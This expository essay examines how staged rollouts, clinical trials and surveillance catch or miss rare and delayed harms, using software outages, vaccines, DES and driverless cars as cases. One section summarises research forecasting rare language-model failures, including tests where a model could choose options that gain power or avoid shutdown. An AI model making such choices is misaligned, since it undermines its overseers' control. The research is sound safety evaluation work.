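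A second stage is useful partly because people sometimes overrule a correct alarm in the first. When Gandalf stopped one update in the Canary environment, the team behind it was sure from experience that the failures were unrelated to its work, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again in Pilot. This time the team investigated more thoroughly and found that its update had caused the failures. A fix was already in place when customers in the Pilot regions reported problems.

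### Drug trials

New drugs reach people in stages too. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find out what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If regulators approve the drug, doctors can prescribe it widely, while the manufacturer and the regulator keep collecting reports of harm. The placebo group serves the same purpose as the control machines, and stopping a trial or withdrawing a drug is like putting the old version back.

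Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have agreed how many people should take a drug before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. For these drugs, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, many of them only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months, to show whether the more common side effects grow or fade with time and to reveal delayed effects that occur in roughly 0.5 to 5 percent of patients. At least 100 should take it for a year. If none of them has a serious side effect, regulators accept this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3 percent of patients would have one within a year.

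According to the guideline, trials with these numbers should give a good picture of side effects that affect about 1 percent of patients within three months, but regulators do not expect them to do so for effects rarer than one in a thousand. The numbers are also based on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months. The guideline calls for larger or longer trials when animal studies or experience with a similar drug suggest a late or rare danger, so the extra protection covers dangers that somebody already suspects.

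Safety problems found after a drug's approval show some of what trials miss. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them, or 32 percent, had a new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study.

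Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, had used a stricter test, counting only boxed warnings and withdrawals. Of 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 10.2 percent received a new boxed warning or were withdrawn. Many of the 548 had not been on sale for long, and after adjusting for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a drug had a 20 percent chance of either outcome over 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, but it took seven years for half of the warnings and withdrawals combined to appear.

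A later study by Lasser and others extended the period to 2009 and covered 748 drugs. Half of the boxed warnings appeared only after a drug had been on the market for twelve years, according to The Hospitalist, and some withdrawals came as late as thirty years after approval. A longer study period will include more late discoveries, so the longer delay doesn't necessarily mean that regulators had become slower.

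Many people can take a drug before it leaves the market. Lasser and colleagues mention five drugs that left the American market during a twelve-month period in 1997 and 1998, after nearly 20 million people had taken at least one of them. Even when a danger was known, the warning could take years to reach every label it belonged on. In 1983, the heart drug timolol received a boxed warning about stopping treatment abruptly, but two drugs of the same class, metoprolol and atenolol, received it only in 1985 and 1987.

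Faster approval may lead to more safety problems, though the evidence is mixed. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports 21.2 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before a 1992 law meant to speed up approval, and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Downing and colleagues found about twice the usual rate of safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit. But they found less than half the usual rate among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps the FDA reviewed some of these drugs quickly because they raised few doubts.

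The newest study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), examined 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 69.2 percent had at least one safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were new entries in the list of warnings and precautions, which the earlier studies did not count, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Problems emerged for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The analyses may have uncovered more harm, or the FDA may have asked for them for drugs it was already worried about.

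The studies behind these percentages cover only approved drugs and leave out the harmful ones that trials stopped, so the percentages don't measure how often trials fail. Some of the later problems had also been foreseen. Researchers had linked the bowel drug alosetron to a dangerous inflammation of the colon before the FDA approved it, and the drug was off the market within a year. Still, the difference from Azure is large. A machine crash an hour after an update is easy to notice, whereas doctors may need years to connect an illness with a pill. By one estimate, doctors and others report fewer than a tenth of adverse reactions to the FDA's voluntary system.

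### The errors that staging catches

Phased deployment works best on an error that is frequent, quick, visible, local and traceable to the change.

Phased deployment can catch rarer faults when the first group is larger. Among 1,500 people, a side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred will very probably turn up, but one that occurs in one in a hundred thousand very probably will not. A longer wait before the next phase also catches faults that take longer to appear. That wait is an hour for Azure's worst faults and some months for a drug.

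An error is visible only if it changes something that people already measure, and if that measurement is specific enough to point to the error. Gandalf missed two faults, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the broken component reported only a generic timeout, which could have had many causes.

An error is local here if its harm falls only on the machines or patients that received the change. If the harm also reaches the comparison group, it hides the difference between the two groups. Connections between software services make it harder to guarantee that an error stays local. When Uber analyzed 500,000 changes to its shared code, it found that 0.3 percent of them affected more than 1,000 services each. Many, but not all, of those services would automatically detect a harmful change and return to the old version.

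Finally, people must be able to trace the harm to the change. Gandalf failed to trace the crash to the deleted folder because a second event came between them. In medicine, a few extra heart attacks caused by a drug are hard to detect among patients who have many anyway, and the international guideline recommends larger trials in such cases.

A patch that crashes every computer it reaches has all five features, and so does a DNA screening rule that holds back many harmless orders. A rule that lets through a rare dangerous order does not, because nobody complains. An operator who adjusts the rule after each stage would therefore hear mostly about harmless orders that were held back, and would tend to loosen the rule. To counter this, the operator would need deliberate tests, such as submitting disguised dangerous orders to see whether the rule stops them.

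### Changes that skip the stages

Staging can't catch even an obvious error in a change that goes everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to work by hand. According to a blog post, *The CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), the update was released at 04:09 UTC, was withdrawn at 05:27, and affected about 8.5 million machines.

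CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks. Besides updating the sensor itself, the company frequently sends it small files that describe new patterns of attack. The update of 19 July was one of these files. The program that checked it allowed for 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The file used the twenty-first, so the sensor tried to read an input that was not there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) acknowledges that the company had never tested a file that actually used the twenty-first input.

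According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company thought the file was safe because of tests from March, its checking program and the success of earlier files of the same type. All four earlier files had worked as expected, but none had made the sensor look for a specific value in the twenty-first input, so their success was no evidence about a file that did. Lindblom's advice to learn from past steps depends on the next step resembling them, and this file differed from the earlier ones in a single field.

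A canary would almost certainly have caught this error. The crash was immediate and obvious, and it hit the machines that received the file. If the file had gone first to 1 percent of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes did not repair the millions of machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. More than 97 percent of the sensors on Windows machines were back online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Error latency was at most a little over an hour, but correction took between five and eleven days for nearly all machines. At Dhahran, the delay was in understanding the problem, since people could have restarted the Patriot in about a minute.

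The faulty code behind the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 had gone through a staged release. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks customers' requests against policies and quotas, and released it region by region from 29 May. Nothing went wrong then because the faulty code ran only in response to a particular kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June, a policy change introduced one with blank fields. Google copies policy data around the world within seconds rather than in stages, so Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code within forty, but one large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover.

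Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection software uses a file of traits that help distinguish bots from people. According to the company's account, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries that doubled the file's size. The file was then too large for the software to load, and the programs that handle customers' traffic failed. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

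The database change was gradual, which made the diagnosis harder. Only the parts of the database that had already changed produced bad files, so the network received a mix of good and bad files and kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack. Core traffic took about three hours to return largely to normal. Gradual deployment helps with diagnosis when the harm stays with the machines that received the change, but here one part of a database could bring down the whole network.

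All three companies responded by extending staged release or adding safeguards around it. CrowdStrike now tests new files on a canary, then sends them to successively larger groups of machines and withdraws them if problems appear, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. It also promised customers more control over when they receive such files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the additional deployment layers and checks as completed. Google said it would spread global data incrementally, leaving time to detect problems, and keep new code in critical programs switched off by default. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' files and add more ways to switch off a feature everywhere at once.

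### Patching while attackers are at work

Two of these failures began in cybersecurity services, which have a good reason to skip staged deployment. CrowdStrike sends out its small files so that sensors can recognize new attacks quickly. Cloudflare refreshes its bot file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. If a file is first tested on a small group of customers for a day, all the others go without the new protection for that day.

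Automatic patching involves the same conflict between testing and speed. Suppose one patch in a thousand disables every machine that installs it, and a trial on a few machines would reveal this. Suppose also that attackers break into one unpatched machine in ten thousand every hour, and that a break-in does as much damage as a disabled machine. Holding the patch back for a trial then saves one machine in a thousand on average and loses one in ten thousand for each hour of waiting, so it is worth waiting up to ten hours. If attackers work ten times as fast, the limit is one hour. The trial may also speed up attackers, because anyone who obtains the patch can compare the old program with the new one and find the flaw.

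Even an hour of testing would expose a fault like CrowdStrike's and, judging by Azure's experience, most other catastrophic faults. It would miss a fault like the one in the networking update, which took at least a day to cause a crash. The operator could block the attack immediately with a temporary measure and take longer to test the full patch. But the temporary measure would also have to reach every machine quickly, as CrowdStrike's file did, and could fail in the same way.

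More staff can make up for some of the lost time. In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of Azure machines quickly against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Li and colleagues set Gandalf to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms, and there were enough engineers to investigate every alarm. In a future patching service, AI systems could perhaps do much of this investigation faster, but some delay would remain. Li and colleagues point out that even if data reached Gandalf almost instantly, it would still have to wait for enough evidence to accumulate. If a fault takes a day to crash a machine, analyzing the crash faster does not shorten that delay.

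## Rare errors and the size of a trial

Waiting longer does little to reveal a rare error. Finding one takes a larger trial, and the required size, which can be calculated, is often larger than anyone could run.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose a product harms each user with probability *p*, independently of the others. One user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* users in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the trial contains at least one case is therefore

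1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the product harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of containing a case. The chance of no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk to each person. For a 95 percent chance of at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, or 30,000 people.

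| People in the trial | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 | Harm to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

Run backwards, the same calculation shows that if *n* people have used a product without harm, the rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among doctors with a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have done an operation more than thirty times without a disaster. The rule also explains the European drug guideline's limit of 3 percent after 100 patients have taken a drug for a year without harm.

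The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one trial in twenty would come out clean. The probability that a particular product is safe also depends on what people knew about it beforehand, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should openly include that knowledge in the calculation. Different assumptions meant to express ignorance can give different results. After 3,000 clean cases, treating all rates as equally likely at the start gives an expected rate of about 1 in 3,000, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 6,000.

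According to the article, basing a decision on a cautious upper limit may also backfire. In the earlier example of an urgent patch, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 justified waiting up to ten hours. But if that rate is only the upper limit after 3,000 harmless patches, the expected rate is 1 in 3,000, which justifies waiting a little over three hours. Waiting the full ten hours would give attackers extra time.

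A trial can include a case of a rare harm without anyone recognizing it, because doctors may put a single illness down to bad luck. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least three cases of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a trial needs about 63,000 participants.

### Harm that also occurs without the product

A trial needs many more people when the same harm also occurs without the treatment. Investigators then have to show that there are more cases than normal, and the normal number varies by chance.

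Intussusception is a dangerous condition in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, it normally affects between 18 and 56 of every 100,000 American infants in their first year. Take 4 in 10,000 as the normal rate, and suppose a vaccine adds 1 in 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference, a trial needs about

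*n* = 7.84 · (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

infants in each of its two groups, where *p*₀ is the rate without the vaccine and *p*₁ the rate with it. That comes to about 700,000 per group. One would expect about 280 cases without the vaccine and 350 with it, and the difference between two such counts easily varies by 25 through luck alone.

Knowing when the harm occurs helps a great deal. If all the extra cases fall within two weeks of a dose, investigators can ignore the rest of the year, and the normal rate for those two weeks is only about 0.15 in 10,000. The same formula then gives about 100,000 infants per group.

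### RotaShield

These are roughly the rates that mattered for RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. The FDA approved it on 31 August 1998, and it was soon recommended for all American infants.

In the trials before approval, intussusception had been more common among vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 in the comparison groups. But even if the vaccine had no effect, there was about a 39 percent chance that at least five of the six cases would occur in the larger, vaccinated group. Researchers could not reasonably conclude from these trials whether the vaccine caused intussusception.

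They sensibly kept watching. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials created a search term for it in the national system of voluntary reports. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports that the system had received 15 reports by 7 July 1999, a little over ten months after approval, and that officials then suspended vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October, when there were 101 confirmed cases.

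Estimates of the added risk range from about 1 in 5,000 infants to about 1 in 12,000. Surveillance found it within a year, partly because the harm came quickly and partly because doctors had been told what to look for. The risk was highest three to seven days after the first dose, at more than thirty times the normal level, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. If the same risk had been spread evenly over the first year and doctors had not been told to look for it, it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

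The next two rotavirus vaccines had to pass much larger trials. More than 60,000 infants took part in each, enough to reveal a risk between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*. That seems right for a risk of 1 in 4,000. But at 1 in 10,000, 30,000 vaccinated infants would produce only about three extra cases, which is weak evidence.

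Neither trial found a problem. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later surveillance in several countries found 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines. At that rate, a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants has a 26 to 45 percent chance of containing at least one extra case. The larger trials could detect risks several times smaller than earlier trials could, but the remaining risk was still too small for them to detect.

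Larger trials also take time. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that new vaccines took eight more years of research. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed at least 350,000 people a year worldwide, most of them in poor countries. A vaccine would not have reached all of them, but the delay surely led to far more deaths than the bowel condition linked to the earlier vaccine would have, since surgeons can usually treat it. A gradual plan to protect the world would involve the same choice whenever a defence was held back for testing.

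### Six cases among millions

Surveillance after release can work faster than it did with RotaShield. The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, American health agencies recommended pausing its use because six women had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. By then, people had received more than 6.8 million doses. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

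Six cases in 6.8 million is less than one in a million. At that rate, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would have had under a 2 percent chance of including a case, yet the agencies recognized the pattern in about six and a half weeks. Low platelets normally make clots less likely, so the two almost never occur together, and even six cases stood out. The women also fell ill within about two weeks of vaccination, and European regulators had just investigated the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

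So a mass release can reveal an error that no affordable trial would find, but the first cases happen to the public. That was bearable here because each case harmed one person and a handful of cases were enough to reveal the problem. If the first case is itself a catastrophe, monitoring millions of people will detect it too late to prevent it.

### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers who build flight controls or reactor protection have to worry about such first cases. For flight controls, they often want the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight to be no higher than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to confirm this by testing. A system that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers would expect to run one copy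 for over a million years, or ten thousand copies at once for 114 years, before seeing a failure.

Fixing each fault as it turns up and extrapolating the improvement, which is close to the hope behind gradual stabilization, can still require an impractically long trial. In one experiment, programmers repeatedly tested a program and repaired it. The share of inputs on which it failed fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing. The figures for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

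Running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not solve this problem. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at very low failure rates takes just as much testing. They make an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This does not help with flight controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second, but it may help with slower services.

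Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year from a different direction. Suppose a system has run for a time *T* without failing, and nobody had any idea of its failure rate at the start, so that every rate was equally plausible. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another year without one is about 91 percent, but the chance of another ten is only 50 percent. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can claim only "relatively modest" reliability on scientific grounds. A decade without failures is therefore weak evidence for a protection that has to last for generations, unless people have other reasons to trust it.

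Driverless cars are the best current test of this arithmetic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

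*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the estimates of RAND and two car companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. The normal approximation is also reasonable with 96 deaths.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the required distance. But that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result about them. Its total also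 combines many versions of the software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each, and a new version could have a rare flaw that none of the old ones had.

The figures for less rare harms are much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 58. The company compiled these figures itself, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police, though Austin was an exception.

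This gives some support to Drexler's view that small failures come before large ones. A car that avoids nearly all serious injuries probably avoids most deaths as well, because much the same mistakes cause both. Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Researchers can run a test like this without waiting for deaths, but it covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, not any that only software would cause.

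Most of Waymo's competitors have to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues about driving, as the statisticians did about clean trials, that how confident people can be after seeing safe operation depends heavily on how confident they could be before it.

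### When the largest losses dominate

People who judge a gradual plan by its record will look at how often it has caused harm and at the average damage its mistakes have done. That average can mislead even when the record is long.

Suppose the smallest loss from a mistake is 1 unit, and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−1.1). Most losses are then small, with about half below 2 units and only one in 2,000 above 1,000. Yet the true average is 11, and half of it comes from the losses above 1,000. A planner with a record of 500 mistakes has a 78 percent chance of having seen none of these. The average of such a record will typically be half the true average or less, and nothing in the record would show that it is too low.

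If the exponent is 1 or smaller, no true average exists. The calculated average tends to keep rising as the record grows, because a new loss eventually exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

Nobody knows whether the mistakes of AI services would follow a heavy-tailed curve, with many small losses and a few enormous ones. Damage from a bad patch easily could, since most programs run on a few machines and some run on hundreds of millions. For losses of this kind, planners learn more from asking what could limit the largest one than from averaging past losses. Past records also can't include any loss that would have ended record-keeping.

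### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

A vaccinated infant who stays healthy gives no sign of having come close to developing the condition, but a language model can give signs that it is close to failing. It chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the thousandth time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to predict failures that have not yet happened.

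A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. An ordinary test with 1,000 queries and one answer to each may record no failures. If researchers instead measure each query's elicitation probability, they can see how close each one came to failing, and how much the highest probability rises as they try more queries.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest values in their test, convert each value *p* to −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the result against the logarithm of *n*. Extending the line gives *Q*(*n*) for numbers of queries they have not tried. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that

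−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A*·*n*^(−*k*)

for some constants *A* and *k*. They expect this pattern because of extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions behave in one of three standard ways. The straight line belongs to one of them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in ten thousand. The original test would most likely have shown nothing, but the logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, the worst in 100,000 once in 60, and the worst in a million once in 15.

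From these values they also calculate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the formula from the beginning of the section, except that each query now has its own probability. The result can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models from 2024. In one experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of following the most extreme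 ones, did worse. It underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

These results are useful but uneven. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the 28 percent of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes such large factors more likely. For these queries, the researchers mainly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that took little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. Their predictions of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

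They also tried the method on models' choices. A model received one of many instructions about its role, such as acting as a health assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions in which the bad option gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

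The method assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers will adapt to the model and that users will find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most a factor of 1,000, whereas deployed models answer billions of queries a day. They think the line would extend further. It might, but ten points from a sample of 1,000 can't show a bend that begins at one query in ten million, which could happen if, for instance, a different kind of query works much better. A developer could reduce some of this uncertainty by repeating the measurement during deployment, as they suggest, and watching for a rise in the highest elicitation probability before the behavior itself becomes common.

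### Dangerous DNA orders

A service that screens DNA orders faces most of these difficulties at once. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the service misses a tenth of the dangerous ones, or one order in a million. A trial would need three million orders from the service's normal business to have a 95 percent chance of including a miss.

This rarity comes mostly from how seldom customers place dangerous orders, so testing the service with disguised ones removes most of it. If the service stops 30 out of 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on its miss rate. With 3,000 out of 3,000, the bound is 0.1 percent. Screening is also slow enough that Butler and Finelli's exception could apply, because a computer can check test sequences much faster than customers send real ones. But the company has to know the right answer for each test, which is easy for a known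 virus and hard for a new sequence whose effects no biologist has studied.

If the service scores how suspicious each order is, the company could also measure near misses. It could record how close the best disguise in 100 came to passing, then the best in 1,000, and estimate how many an attacker would have to try before one passed. The estimate would apply only to disguises made in the same way as those in the test. A clean result on 3,000 tests would be weak evidence that the service could catch an attacker who used a different trick.

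The attacker can also choose *n*. If the service misses one disguised order in a hundred, a single attempt will probably fail, but someone who sends a hundred different versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. A company can prevent this by noticing that the same customer keeps placing orders it has to refuse. It won't notice if the customer spreads the orders over many companies that don't share their refusals.

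## Delayed errors and deployment that outruns its results

A trial large enough to detect a rare harm can still end before the harm appears. Suppose a drug blinds everyone who takes it, but only after ten years. Researchers who watched a million patients for one year would record no cases, and by the rule of three they could correctly put the rate of blindness in the first year at no more than 3 in a million. Watching another million patients for one year would not reveal the harm, because it takes nine more years to appear.

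### How growth hides a delay

Companies usually keep adding users while they wait for results, and this makes a delayed harm look rare. Suppose the number of people who have started using a product doubles every *D* years, and the harm appears *L* years after a person starts. If *N* people have started by today, then *N*·2^(−*L*/*D*) had started *L* years ago, because the number halves with every *D* years one goes back. Only these people have reached the stage at which the harm shows. Their share of all users is

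2^(−*L*/*D*).

If a product's users double every year and its harm takes five years to appear, only 1/32 of current users, or about 3 percent, have used it long enough for the harm to show. A product that eventually harms every user would therefore seem to harm about 3 percent of them.

| Doubling time | Harm after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
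| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 18% | 3% |

The share also determines how much harm has been done but has not yet appeared. If the company stops adding users on the day the thousandth case appears, about 31,000 more cases will follow, unless someone can treat the harm before it shows. The number is the same whether the product harms every user or one in a hundred.

With most real harms, the delay varies from case to case, so some cases appear early, which helps. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* years, and the number of users doubles every *D* years (a growth rate of *g* = ln 2/*D*), the share of the eventual harm that has already appeared is 1/(1 + *g*·*m*). For an average delay of five years and yearly doubling, that is about 22 percent, compared with 3 percent if every case took exactly five years. A harm with a long minimum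 delay has no such early cases.

A pause between stages can reveal the harm in the newest group only if it lasts longer than the delay, *L*. If the delay is five years, a two-year pause ends while the newest group is still healthy. Short pauses still slow the growth, so fewer people are already committed to the harm when the first group shows it. If they stretch the doubling time from one year to two, the first group makes up 18 percent of everyone reached by then, instead of 3 percent.

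### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of estrogen. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. An estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children were exposed to it.

*Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) recounts that four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no benefit from DES, and that doctors prescribed it less often afterwards. But they did not stop, and in a talk of the same title, Hoover (2011) showed a 1957 advertisement that recommended a DES product for all pregnancies. Doctors could have corrected the mistake after the trials without knowing about any delayed harm, because a useless drug is not worth even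 a small unknown risk.

Between 1966 and 1969, the gynecologist Arthur Herbst treated young women at Massachusetts General Hospital for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a rare cancer. Before 1966, the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under fifty. Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* describes how Herbst learned from the patients' mothers that they had taken DES, and how he and two colleagues tested whether the drug was linked to the cancer. They studied seven of these patients and one from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who had been born at the same hospital within five days of her. They then interviewed all forty mothers about drugs taken during pregnancy, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

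Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other thirty-two mothers had. If DES exposure had been unrelated to the cancer, the chance of all seven exposed mothers being in the cancer group would have been about 1 in 2.3 million. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, but the differences were smaller, and both were reasons doctors prescribed DES.

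Because the researchers started with people who were already sick and looked back, they needed to study only forty families rather than follow thousands of babies for twenty years. But this method works only after people have fallen ill. Herbst and his colleagues published their study in 1971, three decades after doctors began prescribing DES to pregnant women. The FDA soon told doctors to stop, but doctors in Europe continued until 1978.

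About 1 in 1,000 daughters of women who took DES developed the cancer, so this harm was rare as well as late. The largest of the 1950s trials gave DES to 840 women, who had roughly 400 daughters. Even if researchers had followed every daughter into adulthood, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a case.

Other harms were very common. Hoover and colleagues combined three long-term studies, covering 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. By age 45, 33.3 percent of the exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5 percent of the unexposed. Among those who had given birth, 53.3 percent of the exposed women had delivered prematurely, compared with 17.8 percent of the unexposed. A trial with 400 daughters would easily have been large enough to detect these differences, but only once the daughters were old enough to have children.

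Doctors noticed the rare harm first because, like the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, it was unusual enough for a few cases to stand out. Nobody had a reason to connect a woman's infertility or premature birth with a drug her mother had once taken.

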